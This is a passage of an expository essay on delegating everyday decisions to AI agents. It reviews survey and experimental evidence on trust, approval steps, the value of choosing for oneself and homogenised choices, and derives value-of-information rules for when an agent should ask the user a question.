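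People chose "the entire amount" in 15.0 per cent of ratings and "none" in 16.0 per cent. The rest chose "a lot" (25.8 per cent), "a moderate amount" (25.6 per cent) or "a little" (17.7 per cent). The answers varied a good deal from one area of life to another:

| Area of life | Average preference (0 = none, 4 = the entire amount) | Ratings of "the entire amount" |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
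| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Workplace and professional support | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

The average ratings were 2.26 for learning, 2.09 for household management and 1.93 for creative work. Companies now market agents largely for travel and messages, which are also the tasks people were most willing to hand over. Even for those tasks, roughly three-quarters or more of the ratings were for delegating less than the whole task.

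However, "the entire amount" does not quite mean full delegation. A person may want an agent to do all the work of arranging a trip but still expect to approve the bill. Wheeler and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should separately measure how much an agent does, how involved the person stays, who leads, and who has authority over consequential steps.

They then used a regression that accounted for each person having given nine ratings to find what predicted wanting more automation. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. On five-point scales, each extra point of trust went with a desire for automation that was 0.473 points higher. The figure was 0.200 for wanting the AI to take the lead and 0.074 for expecting to save money. People who had already used AI for the task scored 0.164 points higher than those who had not, and each extra point of worry that automation would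 make life less fulfilling went with a score 0.077 points lower. People reported their trust and their preference in the same sitting, so we cannot tell from these figures whether trust came first. Someone who likes the idea of handing over a chore may be more likely to say they trust the agent with it.

Concern about privacy did not predict preference after adjustment (0.003, indistinguishable from zero). People still cared about privacy, and their concern was clearly higher for mental health and personal finance than for learning. But the regression in effect compared people who rated the same task and trusted the agent equally, so it left out differences between tasks, such as between sharing bank details and sharing a recipe. Worries about privacy may also have lowered trust, an effect the regression would miss. The same caution applies to the ratings of how much a task affected a person's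 identity or other people's wellbeing, which did not predict preference either.

### How many people asked for approval?

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", which is essentially delegation within limits. Their best evidence comes from an open-ended question about how people would want the AI to do the task. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any. Another wanted it to act autonomously but leave major changes for review.

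People explicitly asked for review, approval or some other form of control in only 8.8 per cent of the 2,156 codable answers, about 190. They asked far more often for help or collaboration (66.2 per cent) or for the AI to carry out the task itself (48.0 per cent), and a quarter of answers included both requests. For scheduling appointments, people asked the AI to do the task in 76.8 per cent of answers.

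The low figure qualifies the conclusion but doesn't overturn it. Nobody asked participants directly whether they wanted to approve the result, and people who want an assistant to "help" may assume that they will decide. On the other hand, the question went only to people who wanted at least some automation, and a single researcher coded the answers. The survey clearly shows that people want to stay involved in many tasks, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that they want an approval step.

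About 88 per cent of the participants also called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, 62 per cent had a positive view of it, and more than half used language models every day, so the wider public may well be more cautious. Participants were also judging imaginary agents, which never made mistakes or interrupted them with questions.

Surveys by commercial publishers give starker results, but their samples are weaker. In July 2026, the newsletter Daily Tech Insider asked its readers about an AI agent on their work computer. According to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*, 72.8 per cent of those who answered said they would let it only make suggestions and would click the buttons themselves. Technology newsletter readers who choose to answer a poll do not represent computer users in general.

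### What people do when they have the choice

The evidence from people's behaviour is different. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 small jobs in a website-management program, such as editing a post, finding a user or deleting a record. One group had only the ordinary screens. A second could also ask an AI assistant to do any of the jobs, and a third had the same assistant and was told to rely on it as much as possible.

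The experiment found no sign that students kept more control where mistakes are hard to undo. They used the assistant no less for deleting records than for other jobs, sending it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, about the same as per lookup, and 0.25 per update. The differences between types of job were not statistically significant. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive, because counting messages does not show whether students worded their requests more carefully when deleting. The students also had little to lose, since the researchers had built the program for the experiment.

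Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, much more than differences between jobs did. Some students used it for many of the jobs and others hardly at all, even in the group told to rely on it. That group made fewer clicks (5.7 per job, against 10.0 with the ordinary screens) but did not finish measurably faster.

Dizon and colleagues conclude that designers cannot expect users to hold back on consequential actions, and should build previews, confirmations and ways to undo changes into the agent. This is a better argument for fixed approval points than the surveys offer. A person in the middle of an errand may not consider that a deletion or payment deserves more care, and a rule can make the agent pause for approval.

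In laboratory experiments with money at stake, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025, *Delegating in the Age of AI*) let participants hand hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf infer that reluctance to use an algorithm may owe less to distrust of AI than to a general wish to decide for oneself.

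The wish to choose for oneself is common but not universal. In *Choosing not to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp designed an experiment to separate the value people place on choosing from any practical benefit it brings. A majority preferred to choose, but a significant minority preferred not to. For people in that minority, each request for approval is an unwelcome task as well as an interruption.

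### The price of a veto

The calculation at the start of this section counted only the mistakes that a user corrects. A user with a veto can also reject a good choice. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such rejections in a bargaining game with 243 participants. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and each player tried to increase the total value of their chips.

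Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An adviser proposed trades for the player to accept or change, a coach commented on the player's own proposals, and a delegate traded on the player's behalf. Players could also ignore the help and trade for themselves. When asked which form they preferred, 44 per cent chose the adviser and 19 per cent the delegate, but only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains.

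The AI's proposals created more value than the players' own under all three arrangements. With the adviser and the coach, players changed, overrode or ignored the suggestions and moved back towards the trades they would have made without help. The delegate's proposals were no better than the adviser's, but they were offered unchanged.

This is good evidence that human review can make results worse, but it applies only partly to everyday errands. In the game, the researchers assigned every chip a value, so players had no unstated preferences for the AI to miss. A diner who overrules an agent's choice of restaurant may have information the agent lacked, such as that a guest can't climb stairs. The clearest improvement was also in the groups' combined gains, and the evidence that individuals did better for themselves by delegating was only suggestive. When a request fully captures what the user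 wants, such as the cheapest refundable train before noon, the game is a closer match and the argument for a veto is weaker.

### Do people want less control once they get used to agents?

Supporters of full delegation can reply that these preferences come from people who have never used a reliable agent. They can argue that people will become less cautious once agents have made a few hundred correct bookings, and that designing products around today's preferences would hold everyone back. Lubars and Tan themselves expected attitudes to change over time.

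In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated. Respondents also chose complete automation more readily than those in a 2019 survey, though the two surveys used different tasks and questions. *If AI can do it, it should* reports that 17 science and technology students, judging 28 tasks, were more open to full automation than participants in earlier research. The students still resisted it for personal and socially meaningful tasks, and the sample is too small to establish a trend.

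But the effect of earlier use was small, about a third that of one extra point of trust. The causation may also be reversed, since people who like delegating are the first to try it. How often participants used language models in general did not predict how much they wanted to delegate, although experience could still increase that wish indirectly by raising trust.

TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment by economists at a Swiss research institute and their colleagues, in which participants could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most delegated from the start to an algorithm that maximised the average payout. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to match the preferences suggested by their past choices. In both cases, participants gained experience over repeated rounds but mostly stuck with their initial decision to delegate or not.

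The second algorithm more closely resembles a personal agent, which also has to infer preferences from past behaviour. People were more likely to abandon it after a round that paid nothing, while a zero payout had no such effect on their use of the simpler algorithm. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason for the difference between them. But a few rounds of lotteries are very different from a year of grocery orders, and a longer record of success might persuade more people to delegate.

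The reply is therefore plausible for particular tasks but unproven as a general forecast. Wheeler and colleagues call for studies that follow the same people through successful delegation and failures, which would test the forecast properly. Until then, a product can allow for both possibilities by letting users loosen the limits one task at a time. Someone whose agent has booked the usual restaurant correctly all year might let it pay deposits of up to £60, but still want to see every reply it drafts to their mother.

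## The case for continuing to decide for oneself

The third view is that people lose something by not deciding, even when an agent decides well. For example, a person may want to write the reply to their mother themselves, even if an agent would write a kinder one. The arguments for full delegation and for approval points, by contrast, depend mainly on how well the agent chooses.

Better-known warnings about autonomous agents concern a different problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow with the control they give up. The paper ranks systems on five levels, starting with models whose output has no effect on what the program does next. It calls only the top level, where a model writes and runs its own code, fully autonomous. An agent that chooses and pays for groceries with tools its developers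 supply is one level below that, even if nobody approves the order.

Mitchell and colleagues worry mainly about safety, privacy and security. For example, an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. Better engineering might remove such dangers, but someone who thinks that choosing is part of living their own life would still have a reason not to delegate.

That person could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence: that people's choices express and shape who they are, that people get worse at choosing when they stop doing it, that choices become more alike when people delegate them, and that delegating many small decisions eventually creates new social norms.

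### Choices that form the chooser

Much of the current debate concerns a proposal by Cass Sunstein, a Harvard legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*. His *Liberal AI* (2026) argues that AI-powered "Choice Engines" could make up for people's biases and lack of information while preserving their autonomy. Sunstein draws on John Stuart Mill, who defended freedom of choice partly because people know their own circumstances best. That defence would weaken if an AI system came to know people's circumstances better than they do.

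Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, points out that Mill also wanted people to decide for themselves because he thought that judgement and the other mental faculties, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". Someone who lets a Choice Engine pick their car may well get a better car, but they never have to weigh price against safety or find out which they care about more. Doing this once hardly matters, but after ten years of it they might have little judgement of their own for deciding when to overrule the system, even though they would still be free to do so.

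The essay distinguishes agency, the capacity to get what one wants, from autonomy, which is deciding what to want. An AI agent could give people more of what they want while they play a smaller and smaller part in deciding what to want. Each recommendation they accept also shapes the tastes that later recommendations are based on, so it becomes hard to tell whether those tastes are their own.

Mill's argument has less force for everyday errands than for choosing a career. He wrote that a person who acts from custom "makes no choice", and most weekly grocery orders are custom in this sense. Letting an agent reorder the same milk, bread and coffee therefore takes away almost no practice in judgement, except in the occasional week when the shopper would have reconsidered the order, perhaps to eat less meat. But many people discover what they want from work only by comparing jobs and trying them.

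Other choices matter because of who makes them. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher Danaher discusses apps that send affectionate messages to a partner on a schedule. Evan Selinger objects that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. Danaher agrees that "I love you" sometimes needs the sender's attention, but he thinks a text to say that one has arrived safely only has to be true. When a task's value lies partly in the result and partly in the attention given to it, he suggests doing it oneself at least some of the time.

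A birthday present may also please less if the recipient learns that an agent chose it. Of all the reasons to keep deciding, this one depends least on how good agents are, because the friend was supposed to think about the present, and a better agent doesn't change that. It may also be part of what people meant when they told Wheeler and colleagues that automation could make life less fulfilling.

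### Does skill at choosing fade?

An old argument for delegation comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of things people can do without thinking. On this view, attention is scarce and people should save it for what matters. Danaher contrasts this with Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage* (2014), which argues that relying on automation weakens the abilities people hoped to save for better uses.

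Carr's evidence includes an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, in which people solved a river-crossing puzzle on a computer. One group's software showed which moves the rules allowed. That group was faster at first, but the group without this help later solved the puzzle more efficiently and with fewer wrong moves. Eight months on, the unaided group also remembered the solution better.

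Cosmos Institute cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments but 17 per cent lower on exams they later took without it.

Both experiments tested people who were learning something, and neither involved an everyday choice. They are good evidence that help can stop a skill from forming, but much weaker evidence about whether an adult who has bought groceries for thirty years would forget how. The risk may be greater for a teenager whose first budget and first search for a flat both go through an agent.

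There is almost no direct evidence that people lose skill by delegating everyday choices. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, write that systematic research on how repeated delegation to language models affects people's capacity to deliberate is "almost entirely absent". A proper test might have some households delegate their shopping and travel for a year while others carried on as before, and then ask everyone to choose unaided.

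Danaher expects some loss of skill but doesn't think it always matters. His bank's software sorts his spending into categories and suggests budgets. He no longer keeps track in his head, and he saves more money than he used to. He would avoid an assistant where the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability would spread to other tasks, and the practical benefit is slight. People should also consider how likely they are to be without the assistant.

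He adds that delegation could strengthen some people's thinking. Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir found that a shortage of money or time absorbs attention and leaves less for everything else. If an agent compared energy tariffs for a household short of money or time, the household might make better decisions about the matters it still handled itself.

But one skill people cannot safely lose while using an agent is judging its work. Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation include this skill. The worry also applies to bounded delegation, because a traveller who no longer knows what a reasonable fare is will approve a bad one.

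### Do delegated choices become alike?

Researchers have much better evidence on sameness. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) measured how much a person's choices differ from other people's (distinctiveness) and how varied that person's own choices are (diversity).

Their first study used the records of 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers made 50 pairs of pages the user already followed and asked GPT-4o to choose one from each pair. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised agent was given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on their posts. The researchers compared both agents' choices with a random pick from each pair.

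In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, which listed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. They made 12,097 choices in all. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items from the same catalogues. This time the personalised agent worked from a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A negative number means the agent's choices were more popular, or covered a narrower range, than those in the comparison.

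| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, compared with random picks from pages the user followed | | |
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Range of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Psychological range | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, compared with people's own choices | | |
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Range of topics | +0.29 | no clear difference |
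| Psychological range | +0.29 | −0.18 |

For Facebook pages, psychological range means how much followers' personalities varied from page to page. For the catalogues, the researchers measured it by the average distance between numerical representations of the items.

The generic agent favoured popular options in both studies, slightly on Facebook and overwhelmingly in the catalogues. Personalisation removed more than half of this effect on Facebook, and in the catalogues it produced choices that were more unusual than people's own. But it also made the agent's choices for each person less varied, although in the catalogues this reduction was small and appeared on only one of the two measures.

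The second study is more convincing because the Facebook study compared the agents' choices with a coin toss between two pages the user liked. A person choosing deliberately might also have chosen the better-known page more often or kept to a few favourite topics, so some of the difference may come from having any preference, rather than from using an agent.

Matz and colleagues also varied how the agents worked. Both kinds of loss grew when an agent picked items one at a time instead of all at once, and when it relied on the person's previous choices in the same field instead of a general profile. A grocery agent, which places one order after another based on past orders, could therefore narrow a person's diet more than the main results suggest. But agents that knew someone's past choices in a field were better at preserving differences between people, so that adventurous choosers tended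 to get more adventurous selections, especially when the agent picked everything at once.

All the agents used OpenAI models, and the study measured what they picked, not how much anyone enjoyed it. Nobody lived with an agent's choices for a year, so the study cannot show that delegation changes who people become, which is the question that motivated it. The study suggests letting users set how much an agent explores, which might be enough to fix the problem for films.

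How much it matters if agents all make the same choices depends on what they are choosing. Few people will mind if everyone's agent buys the same washing powder. With films, books and music, a narrower range gives people fewer chances to develop new tastes. Restaurants also pose a practical problem, because a restaurant has too few tables for thousands of agents to book it at once.

### From small choices to social norms

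Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno consider what happens when millions of people delegate. They use "AI delegation" to mean adopting an AI system's answer in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought of one's own, which goes further than looking up information.

AI models may create a feedback loop in which developers train them on records of human behaviour, the models influence what people do, and developers train the next models on records of the changed behaviour. Filtering machine-written text out of the training data would not prevent this, because the behaviour itself has changed before anyone records it. People may also adopt values that came from a model's training and its maker's decisions, while believing they are getting neutral information.

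A personal agent could create the same loop on a smaller scale. After it has ordered for a household for a year, the purchase history it uses to infer the household's tastes consists mostly of its own decisions. If the family has grown tired of the pasta it orders but hasn't said so, the history will still show them buying it every week.

Norms could shift in a similar way. If most people's agents answered invitations within seconds, someone who took two days to think about one might begin to seem rude, whether or not they used an agent.

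For now this is a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure what people intend or report, not how much they actually rely on AI in important decisions. They also don't think convergence is inevitable, since a variety of models, personalisation and access to human experts could all weaken it. They cite work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that convergence on one algorithm can leave a society worse off, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker taken alone.

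This argument is a weak reason for any one person to keep doing their own shopping, because their choice makes almost no difference to the total. It matters more to developers and regulators, who can affect how alike the agents are.

### When a user asks a model to make a life decision

Developers could also train a model to hand certain decisions back. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this. In one of its six parts, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer.

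In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by having the user argue that the model should decide, for example because the user was under stress. Each of the 25 models answered 500 such requests. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults on a list.

The average score was 39.2 per cent. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. OpenAI's models ranged from 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini to 48.8 per cent for o3. Typically, a model expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

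The newest models in the test were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the scores are a poor guide to the products of late 2026. The test also covers only a single reply to an invented user, and it is based on the assumption that handing the decision back supports the user's agency. The 468 people who assessed a sample of replies from across the benchmark often disagreed with each other. Individual ratings agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model's ratings agreed with the human average at 0.58.

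An agent can also recommend an option and leave the decision to the person. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative research note, proposes that a model should advise rather than decide, but still recommend something if the user asks and it has enough context. In one example, a product manager at a bank feels an "itch" to do something else. The ideal reply sketches some options, then asks what is behind the itch. The manager works out that they want more meaningful work, which they had not said and perhaps had not known. An agent that simply applied for suitable jobs would have skipped this reflection.

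### Choosing not to choose

The users in Sturgeon and colleagues' test had asked the model to decide, so refusing them overrides their own choice. Sunstein distinguishes first-order agency, which is making a choice, from second-order agency, which is deciding whether and when to make it. First-order agency can be an immense burden, and a person may sensibly pass it to a doctor, an employer or an algorithm. Sunstein's *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) describes forcing people to choose when they would rather not as a form of paternalism.

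People also leave many things undecided already. In Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default*, Sunstein points out that phones and printers come with default settings that most owners have no reason to think about. He regards making people choose each one as itself an intrusion on autonomy, because it would use up their limited attention. Danaher similarly points out that someone who answers "I love you" out of habit has given it no more thought than an app would. If automated messages are wrong because they are thoughtless, many human messages are wrong too.

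These replies refute any general rule against delegating, but they are a weaker defense of delegating over a lifetime. A default ring tone stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas an agent keeps adjusting its choices as it learns, and a company controls how it adjusts them. Danaher considers whether this difference in control separates assistants from habits, but doubts that the distinction is clean, since people also absorb many habits from the culture around them.

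Drawing on Mill, Cosmos Institute worries that people could lose the judgement they need to opt out of delegation. This suggests that delegation remains a person's own choice as long as they can see what the agent is doing and tell whether they like it. Doing their own shopping one week in ten would be an easy way to check that they still can.

For Sunstein, whether to choose depends largely on the costs of deciding and the costs of mistakes. The case for deciding oneself adds another term. Delegating is worthwhile when

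*d* + *m*₁ > *m*₂ + *v*

Here *d* is the cost of making the decision oneself, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the expected losses from one's own mistakes and the agent's, and *v* is what making the decision is worth to the person. Suppose that choosing a film takes 15 minutes of someone's time, valued at £3, and that they and the agent choose equally well. They should delegate if *v* is below £3, and choose for themselves if they enjoy choosing enough to put *v* above £3.

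For the weekly milk, *v* is close to zero. For a career or a marriage, it may exceed anything an agent could save, because the person has to live as someone who made that choice, and their reasons for it are part of what they are committing to. The claims about expression and formation are therefore strong for careers and relationships but weak for most groceries, unless the person loves cooking or is trying to change how they eat. Loss of skill matters wherever a person might have to take over from the agent or check its work. Sameness matters most in questions of taste. For social norms, groceries and replies to invitations could matter as much as careers because there are so many of them.

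Most people put *v* above zero for at least some purchases. When Sunstein asked people about "predictive shopping", in which a system uses a person's previous choices to buy things for them, most preferred to choose for themselves.

### Where the three positions part

No experiment can tell a person how much they should value making a decision. But supporters of full delegation, of approval points and of deciding for oneself also disagree about how agents and people behave, and evidence can help with that. Their disagreements come down to five questions:

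- Can an agent find out what a person needs when the person hasn't said? Full delegation depends on it. Supporters of approval points expect the user to catch what the agent missed, and those who would keep deciding reply that some needs become clear only through choosing.
- When should an agent act without being asked? An early start saves the most effort, but it may also settle a matter before the person has thought about it.
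- Does people's trust follow the agent's reliability? If it doesn't, they will delegate the wrong decisions, however carefully they set the limits.
- Does human approval catch the agent's mistakes? Bounded delegation has the most to lose if people stop reading what they approve.
- Whose interests does the agent serve? Even a person who places no value on choosing has a reason to keep a decision if the agent would make it for somebody else's benefit.

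## Why personal needs stay hidden, and when a question is worth asking

A person who asks an agent to book dinner for four on Friday nearly always wants more than that. The rest may seem too obvious to say, or it may apply only to this Friday. The person may never have noticed what they look for in a restaurant, or may have no preference until they compare two. The reason matters because a question can bring out a fact the person knows, but not a preference they haven't formed yet.

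### Needs that people could state

Describing every preference takes time, and people expect whoever helps them to fill in some of the gaps. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) treats it as sensible for users to mention only the preferences worth the effort and to accept a result that is good enough. Someone who wants a picture of a robot under a tree may slightly prefer an oak, but not enough to say so. The model then fills the gap with whatever is typical. If a user asks for a flag beside the Eiffel Tower without saying which, the model will draw a French one.

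Filling gaps in a request with common choices works less well when a need is obvious only to the person who has it. A household that has never eaten pork may not think to say so in a grocery order, and an agent that goes by what most shoppers buy may add bacon. The agent would have avoided the mistake if it had checked the household's last two years of receipts. Such a detail is inferable information, meaning the agent can recover it from the user's history.

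Past behaviour doesn't reveal a one-time need. Suppose a traveller who always takes the cheapest train wants a direct one this Friday because she is bringing a cello. Her past bookings give no sign of the cello, so it is ask-only information, which only the user can supply. A long history of choosing the cheapest train may even make the agent more confident that she wants it this time.

### Needs that people have not noticed

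Some people choose quiet restaurants for years and believe they choose them for the food. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that such mistakes are common. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

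In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such word pairs, memorising the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the words but almost never gave them as a reason, saying instead that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices largely from general beliefs about what makes a plausible reason. They acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

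Newer evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then said how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. On average, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all those choices, which suggests that they were not just inferring their reasons from their behaviour.

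The two sets of findings are compatible because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes they had named and displayed, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby, whereas few shoppers would think of position as a reason to buy stockings. An agent is therefore likely to get a useful answer if it asks a diner whether noise matters in a restaurant, and a less reliable one if it asks why they liked the last place. It could also look for a pattern in the diner's choices, such as never returning to places with live music, and ask whether the pattern is right.

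### Preferences that form during the choice

Sometimes there is no preference to notice yet. People often construct a preference while someone is asking about it, as Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Part of the evidence is preference reversals, in which two ways of asking that should be equivalent produce different answers. In their edited book of the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) ask how far a preference can be said to exist if its direction depends on the method of asking.

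Hsee (1996) showed a preference reversal with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary would pay $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one, but people who saw both would pay $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later attributed such reversals to how easily people can evaluate each feature on its own. A torn cover is easy to judge, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with twice as many.

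In the preface to *The Construction of Preference*, Sunstein writes that most consumers might prefer a small television to a medium-sized one, but many will favour the medium-sized one once a large one is added to the options. An agent that asked "small or medium?" would record a preference that adding a large television could reverse.

Asking more questions does not solve this problem. Simon (2008) notes that psychologists have described forming a preference as building something rather than uncovering it. On that view, there is no existing preference for the questions to reveal. A new hiker who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread on a boot) cannot say how much of it they want. If the agent insists, the hiker may guess, and the agent will then store the guess as a fact.

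Showing or explaining something is more likely to help. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, borrow three types of product feature from economics. People can answer a plain question about a search feature, such as price. They need examples to judge an experience feature, which they recognise when they see it. They need an explanation to judge a credence feature, such as the difference between viscose and lyocell.

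Saracay and colleagues tested this on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, though not about the same features. They then stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after reading an explanation. But the researchers counted any non-blank answer as a preference, so the study cannot show that these preferences would last or lead to a better sweater.

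*DiscoverLLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to writing. A user who asks for a poem about "an animal" may not realise that they want it to be about a pet until they read one about a dog.

Both papers simplify the psychology by treating preferences as already formed. Saracay and colleagues' simulated shopper has a target item from the start, and the agent only makes the shopper aware of the item's features. *DiscoverLLM* likewise assumes that users have preferences they haven't yet recognized. But which dictionary Hsee's buyers valued more depended on what they saw. An agent that decides which options to show may therefore influence what its user wants, even unintentionally.

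### What one question is worth

When the user does know the answer, the agent still has to decide whether getting it justifies the interruption. It can compare the expected result of acting now with the expected result of asking first. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is right (in the earlier calculation about approval, it was the chance of a mistake). A right choice gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L* and a question costs *c*. Acting now is worth, on average,

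*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

If the answer always leads to the right choice, asking first is worth *G* − *c*. Asking is the better option when

(1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the value of the information, which is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by how much better a right choice is than a wrong one.

If *G* = 10, *L* = 5 and *c* = 1, the agent should ask when 15 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, that is, when *p* is below about 0.93. An agent that is 90 per cent sure should ask, because the question is worth 1.5, but one that is 95 per cent sure should act, because the question is worth only 0.75. A more serious mistake raises the threshold. If a guest might have a nut allergy and the wrong dish would mean a loss of 500, the agent should ask even when it is 99 per cent sure.

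The rule assumes that the answer is accurate, that the agent knows *p*, and that *G*, *L* and *c* are measurable on the same scale. People's limited insight into their own preferences weakens the first assumption. If following the user's answer leads to the right choice with probability *r*, the agent should ask when

(*r* − *p*)(*G* + *L*) > *c*

With *r* = 0.95 and the same illustrative values, asking is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 0.88. If the person has not yet formed a preference, *r* may be no higher than *p*, in which case asking wastes their time.

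An agent that overestimates *p*, its chance of being right, asks too few questions. If it is right 80 per cent of the time but believes it is right 95 per cent of the time, it will skip a question that has a benefit of 3 and a burden of 1.

Real errands have many possible outcomes and questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, generalized the rule to handle these. A language model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question the agent could ask, the model predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities and the best choice. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain after subtracting a penalty for asking it, and repeats this until no question is worth asking.

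Dong and colleagues tried this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also kept asking questions for longer when the stakes were higher, unlike an agent that stops at a fixed level of confidence. But the model's probabilities were less reliable for diagnosis than for guessing animals. In one comparison, at the highest penalty per question, the method did worse than asking nothing. The researchers also set the penalty themselves and did not measure how much questions bother people.

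### Who loses when the agent guesses

One answer can reveal several preferences. A traveller who wants a cheap hotel probably wants cheap restaurants too. In May 2026, Park and colleagues published a mathematical model of how many questions a generative tool should ask when preferences are correlated in this way.

Each user in the model has *n* yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Any single preference may depart from the group's pattern, with a probability called the noise rate. The tool knows the patterns but not the user's group. It asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest. If *B* guesses are wrong, the user's benefit is

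*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*

Each question therefore costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, two groups of equal size and a noise rate of 0.1. A tool that asks nothing gets half the preferences right on average, for a benefit of 5. Asking one question raises the benefit to about 7.4, because the answer usually reveals the user's group. At a noise rate of 0.4, the answer is so weak a guide to the other nine preferences that asking gives a benefit of about 4.7. This is less than the 5 from not asking, so the tool should not ask.

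The result is worse for the minority when one group is much larger. Suppose nine users in ten belong to the majority, and each user has six preferences that exactly match their group's pattern. If the tool asks nothing and assumes majority tastes, nine users get a benefit of 6 and the tenth gets 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, everyone gets 5. A tool that maximises the average will therefore ask nothing and get all six preferences wrong for the minority.

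Park and colleagues also considered designers who give more weight to users who do badly. Asking about everything would make users equal, but only by reducing everyone's benefit to zero. As designers care more about equality, the best number of questions can therefore rise at first and then fall.

They checked the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, this time treating a question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit. With a strong concern for equality, the best number was nine, and with an even stronger one, it was best to ask about all ten kinds.

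The model assumes that the tool has perfect information about how tastes vary across the population, which no real agent has, and that questions burden everyone equally. But it shows a real danger in using the value-of-information rule with population averages. The agent will be most confident about the typical user, and so least likely to ask the people whose needs it is most likely to miss. An agent that serves one person for years can reduce this danger by learning how much that person differs from the average.

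### Answers that help with later tasks

A personal agent can also reuse an answer. If it applies to *n* similar tasks, asking is worthwhile when

*n*(1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) > *c*

With the same illustrative numbers and *p* = 0.95, the question is worth 0.75 for one booking and 1.5 for two. Since its cost is 1, asking is justified for two bookings but not for one.

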